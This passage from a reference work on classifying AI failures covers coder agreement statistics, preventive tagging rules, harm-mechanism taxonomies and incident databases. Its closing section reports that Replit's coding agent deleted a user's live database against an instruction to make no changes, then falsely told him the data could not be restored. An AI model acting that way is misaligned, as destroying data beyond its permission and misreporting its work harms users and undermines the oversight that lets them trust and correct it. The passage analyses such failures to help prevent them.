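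The usual measure of agreement between coders is kappa, which corrects for luck. Suppose two people assigned preventability codes at random, but in the proportions of the table above. They would still agree on about 35% of the cases. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two coders agreed on 30 of the 43 cases, or 70%, kappa would be a bit over 0.5. For ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so ratings three levels apart count nine times as much as ratings one level apart.

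A small test of other taxonomies shows how hard it can be to code incidents consistently. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database using five taxonomies: severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, general domain of risk, and a finer subdomain. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, which a common rule of thumb rates as "fair" and "moderate" respectively.

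The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus, and the project compared eight language models' ratings with it. The taxonomy for cause is the closest to agency and lifecycle stage. It has three ratings per incident, including one for intent and one for timing. On those 30 ratings, every model matched the consensus more often than the two reviewers had matched each other.

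Agreement between experts is a low baseline for judging how well a model matches their consensus. Suppose two experts agree on 60% of ratings, and when they disagree, the consensus matches each one's rating equally often. Each expert then matches the consensus 80% of the time, so a model that matches it 70% of the time beats the 60% "human baseline" but does worse than either expert. A fairer comparison would use each expert's agreement with the consensus, or a consensus from people who weren't part of the baseline.

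The models did badly on the EU risk level at first, and four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After the project clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies. But the project developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not carry over to new ones. Reclassifying one of the ten incidents also moves an exact-match score by ten percentage points. The severity figure uses 100 ratings, but these also come from only ten incidents.

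Larger studies have found better agreement, though again not with the 2019 schema. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on 150 of them. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and conventionally needs to reach 0.80 to support firm conclusions. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, so they treat their findings about failures as provisional. Improper and malicious use were among the hardest categories for their coders to tell apart, and that distinction is close to the schema's distinction between intentional and malicious.

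Practice and clearer definitions probably help. In a pilot round for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which classifies failures of AI agents, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because borderline cases were ambiguous and coders read the finer categories inconsistently. It rose to between 0.61 and 0.79 in the final coding.

Preventability may be the hardest dimension to code, judging by medicine, where reviewers have tried for decades. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had a Dutch hospital committee review the records of 50 patients who had died a second time. When a different doctor presented the case, kappa was 0.66 for whether medical care had caused harm, but 0.03 for whether the harm was preventable. The second figure comes from a handful of cases and could easily be much too low. Klein and colleagues blame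 the lack of a clear definition of preventability, and the 2019 schema doesn't have one either.

*Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, a larger study of harm from drugs, gives more reliable numbers. Clinicians deciding whether an event was preventable reached a kappa of 0.53 to 0.55, depending on the assessment method. When they had to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable, kappa fell to between 0.30 and 0.40. The three methods gave nearly the same results, so the disagreement came mostly from the clinicians rather than the method.

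Coders must make a similarly fine judgment between PS and PD, the middle levels of the 2019 schema. Unless they have shown that they can tell the two apart, it would be safer to merge the two levels when counting cases.

### A checking procedure

The following routine won't remove disagreement, but it should make most errors visible.

1. **Have two people code the case independently.** They should start from the same description of the failure and the same documents. Where a dimension has several codes, each coder marks the main one, so that kappa is easy to calculate. They should calculate it for each dimension before they discuss anything. CSET's annotators follow a similar routine, with peer review and random quality checks on top, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page still warns readers that mistakes happen.
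2. **Write down the reason for each code.** A sentence is usually enough, as long as it names the evidence. For Tay, it might be "AN, because Microsoft expected abuse and researchers had warned about learning software since 2008". Another coder can then argue with the reason, which is hard to do with two letters.
3. **Mark how certain each code is.** "Known" and "likely" will do, and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy already makes a similar distinction. News reports often leave out technical details, and some facts are lost for good. If the coders still disagree after discussing a case, they should record both codes.
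4. **Recode when new evidence arrives.** The new string needs a date and a source, and the old one should stay on file. Without dates, the old and new strings for the Uber crash would look like a disagreement between two coders.

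## Using the codes: choosing a response and comparing with incident databases

Scott and Yampolskiy don't recommend a remedy for any category of failure. Someone who has coded a case as AN, PS, LD knows that people should have foreseen a design flaw and could have fixed it with some effort, but still has to work out the fix. Later work offers some help, though none of it starts from the 2019 codes.

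### Rules for systems that have not failed yet

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) borrowed the idea of tags from the 2019 schema and applied it to systems that are still working. Their tags describe an AI component and the larger system around it, so a company can use them before launch.

Four of the tags are about whether people could step in before a malfunction becomes an accident:

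- **Time delay** is roughly how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect (seconds, hours or days).
- **Observability** runs from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings are trivial to understand.
- **Human attention** is how much time operators spend checking the AI when nothing seems wrong, or how long they leave it between checks.
- **Correctability** runs from 0 (impossible to correct) to 5 (trivial). It is high if operators can turn the AI off without disrupting everything else.

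The analyst then lists each thing the AI controls and estimates the most damage each could do if a human adversary took over the AI. To estimate the risk of accidents, the analyst combines coupling, which is how closely the AI is connected to other components, with the complexity of those connections. This part comes from Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents", which holds that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will inevitably have accidents that their operators can't make sense of.

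Williams and Yampolskiy attach if-then rules to the tags. Under one rule, if the time delay is very small and either observability or attention is poor, the system should have an oversight component or a monitoring protocol, unless its effects are trivial. Under another, if correctability is low and nobody can take the system offline, its owner should maintain a backup that doesn't use AI.

A Roomba robot vacuum triggers the first rule, because it acts within seconds and its owner may not check on it for weeks. A camera that recognised unusual objects would make the robot much more expensive, so Williams and Yampolskiy suggest warning owners to look in the dust bag when something small goes missing. The second rule doesn't apply, since anyone can turn a Roomba off and sweep the floor. Williams and Yampolskiy put the maximum damage at about $200. A similar robot later got tangled in the hair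 of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics, and they acknowledge that this was worse than they had thought possible.

The rules are sensible, but they depend on properties of the system rather than on how it failed. Many of them come from theories of nuclear and industrial accidents, and the case studies illustrate them without testing whether they prevent failures.

### Responses to harm that has already happened

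*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), by CSET researcher Hoffmann, is closer to what Scott and Yampolskiy hoped for. She derived six "harm mechanisms" from more than 200 incidents, checked them against a random sample of another 200, and discussed how to mitigate each one. The last column below is this reference's own attempt to match the mechanisms to the 2019 agency codes.

| Mechanism | What happens | Suggested responses | Nearest agency codes |
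|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Ban unacceptable uses; set rules and oversight for accepted ones, such as weapons | AM, AI |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system against its developer's wishes | Restrict outputs and access; test for misuse before release | AM |
| Attack | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Assume that parts of it will be compromised and build in redundancy | AM |
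| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | Better testing; a way to challenge decisions before a human | AA, AN |
| Failure of human oversight | The person in charge misses the system's mistakes or goes along with them | Design the system around human attention and reaction times | AA, AN |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does harm in the place where people use it | Assess its impact, with the people affected, before adopting it | AA, AN |

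The table shows a weakness in the agency codes. AM covers three mechanisms with different remedies, because it doesn't record *whose* malice was involved. Banning a product makes sense if its developer meant harm, but it makes much less sense if one customer in a million did. A coder who wants to choose a response should therefore record both the code and who intended the harm.

Integration harm is also useful for classifying some of the awkward cases in the 2019 paper. Hoffmann puts the Starbucks scheduling software in this category. The software matched staffing to predicted customer traffic, as the company wanted, but it gave workers unpredictable hours and incomes. Asking the workers beforehand might have helped, but more testing of the software's accuracy wouldn't have.

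Hoffmann acknowledges that some remedies have limits. Guardrails that stop a model from writing phishing emails will probably also stop it from writing some legitimate ones. Explanations of an AI system's output are supposed to help human supervisors catch its errors, but in some studies they have made the supervisors' biases worse.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* by Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (March 2026) starts instead from what organisations actually did after AI failures. The researchers took 9,705 news articles from three incident collections and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the responses mentioned in each. The model found responses in about 6,900 articles and sorted them using an existing MIT list of mitigations, which the researchers had extended from 23 subcategories to 32.

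About 40% of the 23,994 labels fell in the nine new subcategories. These include switching off a feature, court action, compensation and market restrictions. The original list came from published frameworks, so it seems that such frameworks leave out much of what happens after an incident. (The study's headline figure of a 67% increase in coverage compares the number of labels in new and old subcategories. The number of subcategories grew by 39%.)

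Despite its title, the study doesn't show which responses work. One of the new categories is "Avoidance & Denial", for organisations that reject responsibility, which seems to mitigate only their legal exposure. Popchanovska and colleagues say they map each category of failure to mitigation strategies, but their results only classify the responses and don't report which kinds of failure they followed. They also count articles, so a famous incident can count many times. The data could still be a good starting point if someone coded the failures on the 2019 dimensions and then compared the responses, including whether the same failure happened again.

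### How the AI Incident Database began

Another way to find a response is to compare a new failure with old ones, and the AI Incident Database was built for this purpose. According to its *Database Roadmap*, its first data set combined three lists in 2019, from Yampolskiy, Catherine Olsson and Sam Yoon. The database still credits Yampolskiy with incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos. Incident 36, in which a woman was accused of jaywalking because of her photo on a bus, also appears in the 2019 paper, although the database credits it to Olsson.

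*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a database meant to show what can go wrong when someone deploys a particular kind of system. For example, a company about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and find that Facebook once translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and that police then arrested the user. McGregor modelled the database on aviation records and a catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

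The AI Incident Database was deliberately designed without one official taxonomy. The Partnership on AI, which ran the project, includes both technology companies and civil society groups, and its members disagreed too much to settle on one. Outside groups can instead add their own labels to the same incidents. The database's *List of taxonomies* now has three, and Scott and Yampolskiy's 2019 schema isn't among them.

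### What the three taxonomies record

**CSET's harm taxonomy** mainly covers consequences. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, its definition of AI harm has four parts: (1) an identifiable entity experienced (2) a harm event or issue that (3) can be directly linked to the behaviour of (4) an AI system. Annotators record deaths, injuries, the sector, how autonomously the system was operating, and whether the harm fell on people with a protected characteristic such as race.

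The full list of fields, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, also includes whether people built or deployed the AI to do the harm. If they did, annotators note whether the reported harm was the expected one, a distinction the 2019 schema doesn't make. Other fields separate tests from ordinary use, and controlled conditions from real ones. The Uber crash would be coded as a developer's test in operational conditions, which is more informative than the code LT.

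By 2024, Paeth and colleagues had counted 214 incidents with these labels, out of more than 750 in the database. CSET reports that it annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and it has since stopped annotating.

**Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF)** classifies incidents by technical cause. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) describe how an annotator first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which news reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to infer what technology the system probably used, and uses the goal and the technology to infer the likely technical cause. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential".

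In 2022, Pittaras and McGregor had applied GMF to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database, and 51% of the labels were only "potential". Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents in 2024. The most common known cause on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. The term means roughly that a system performed badly in situations unlike its training data.

The procedure is a reasonable way to get information from thin press reports, but if annotators use old labels to choose new ones, an early mistake about chatbots, for example, can spread to later chatbot incidents. The counts of common causes are therefore less independent than they look.

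**The MIT causal taxonomy** has three fields: entity, intent and timing. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) trace it to Yampolskiy's pathways matrix, not the 2019 schema. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page supports this by noting that Yampolskiy never defined "deployment", which the page defines as use by end users and not just developers. The taxonomy splits the matrix's single list of causes in two, so a coder can record separately whether a human, an AI or something else caused the harm and whether the harm was intentional.

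This taxonomy has by far the widest coverage because a language model applies it. The model summarises and classifies each incident, then rates its severity in a separate step (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The database's own copy of the labels covers 988 incidents, while Hoffmann put the whole database at more than 1,200 in October 2025.

| Taxonomy | Consequences | Agency | Preventability | Lifecycle stage | Main additions |
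|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy | Yes, in more detail | Partly: whether people meant the AI to do harm | No | Partly: test or ordinary use | Autonomy, sector, numbers killed and injured |
| GMF | No | No | No | No | Goal, technology, technical cause, certainty |
| MIT causal taxonomy | No, but a companion taxonomy covers types of risk | Intentional or unintentional | No | Before or after deployment | AI as the causing entity |

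None of the three databases has a field for preventability. This is understandable, since press reports rarely contain enough detail to judge it, but readers therefore can't use the databases to identify which incidents would have been easiest to avoid.

The MIT taxonomy's timing field is a poor substitute for Scott and Yampolskiy's lifecycle stage. The MIT labels place 97% of incidents after deployment, whereas Scott and Yampolskiy use the operation code for only nine of their 43 cases. The results differ mostly because the fields are defined differently. The MIT field records when the risk occurs, and most reported harm occurs once people are using a product. The 2019 code records when the fault was introduced, which is much more useful to someone trying to prevent another failure.

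### How often does someone intend the harm?

Counts of intent vary enormously:

| Source | Cases | Label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), this reference's count | 43 | Malicious | 9% |
| The same cases | 43 | Intentional or malicious | 23% |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | 92 | Some degree of malicious intent | 9% |
| First edition of CSET's taxonomy, on the AI Incident Database | 100 | Deliberate or expected | 4%, with another 24% unclear |
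| MIT labels on the AI Incident Database | 988 | Intentional | 42% |

The MIT AI Risk Repository, whose charts cover the full set of incidents, gives the share of intentional ones as "about half".

Part of the gap between 9% and 42% arises because the labels are defined differently. Williams and Yampolskiy looked for malice and found eight cases. In three, people manipulated social media systems or chatbots, much as they did with Tay. Two were hacks, and one was a fake video of an official. In the other two, the supposed malice was the AI's own. A video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower players, and Wikipedia bots undid each other's edits. The 2019 schema counts only human intent, so at most six of the eight cases would qualify under it.

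The MIT taxonomy uses "intentional" much more broadly, to cover any harm that is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether or not anyone wanted the victims harmed. In the 2019 paper's cases, malicious failures make up 9% and all deliberate failures 23%, so the definition could plausibly account for about 14 percentage points.

Fraud could account for about as much again. The MIT labels put 193 incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, a group that also includes plagiarism and fake sexual images. If all of these are intentional, removing them leaves 223 intentional incidents out of 795, or 28%, fairly close to the 23% in the 2019 paper. Such cases were rare in 2021, when Williams and Yampolskiy found one fake video among 92 incidents. By 2026, the most common primary purpose of the systems involved, as listed in the MIT AI Risk Repository, was making deepfake videos.

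This arithmetic is rough. The 2019 cases were hand-picked, and the first CSET edition also had a fairly broad definition but found only four deliberate cases in 100. The labels are also unreliable. In the MIT data, 416 incidents are labelled intentional but only 289 are labelled as caused by a human or "other", so at least 127 must be labelled both intentional and caused by an AI. The model probably often labels the AI as the cause when a person used it to deceive someone, since it seems unlikely that so many AI systems had harmful plans of their own.

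But Hoffmann's hand-coded sample points in the same direction as the MIT figures. At least 48 of her 200 incidents (24%) were either harm by design or misuse, not counting those she could assign to just one of the two. She still found that most incidents were unintentional, partly because she assumed so in borderline cases. She also warns that the database depends on journalists, who have recently paid a lot of attention to misuse.

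So intentional harm has almost certainly become a larger share of *reported incidents*, but this is weak evidence about failures. A scam that uses a cloned voice is an incident, but if the voice is convincing, the software has performed its expected function and hasn't failed in Leveson's sense.

### Replit's coding agent, coded three ways

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code on request. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no more changes without permission. It also wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was separating development databases from live ones.

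The codings that follow are this reference's own.

In the 2019 schema, the Replit deletion fits the codes CCF, AN, PS and LD. It threatened a business with financial loss (CCF), although the code can't show that recovering the data averted most of that loss. Replit was negligent (AN) because engineers had for decades kept development work away from live data to prevent this kind of accident. Building that separation into a product with many users takes some work, so PS fits better than PT. The stage is design (LD) because the agent's access to the live database was part of how the product worked. A coder could add LO for Lemkin's decision to keep using the agent on live data after it had made mistakes.

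In the pathways matrix, this failure fits cells c and d. The unsafe access was a mistake made before deployment (c), and the agent's failure to follow an instruction resembles the misinterpreted command in d. Cell h ("independently", after deployment) doesn't fit because the agent didn't modify itself, even though nobody told it to delete anything.

In the MIT causal taxonomy, the incident's codes are AI, unintentional and post-deployment, because the AI system's action caused the harm, nobody expected it, and a customer was using the product. A coder who blames Replit's decision to allow the access could defend "human" as the entity.

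The MIT coding records that the agent acted against its instructions, which is what made the incident alarming. The 2019 coding omits this, but it is more useful for choosing a remedy because it points to the design decision that Replit later changed. Neither records that the agent gave Lemkin false information about the recovery, which could have made a temporary loss permanent.

The 2021 rules would have been even more useful if someone had applied them before launch. The agent's commands took effect within seconds and Lemkin wasn't approving each one, so the agent needed monitoring. Williams and Yampolskiy also recommend conventional, non-AI safeguards wherever an AI controls something that could do a lot of damage. Keeping the live database separate is one such safeguard, and it works even if nobody understands why the agent ignored its instructions.
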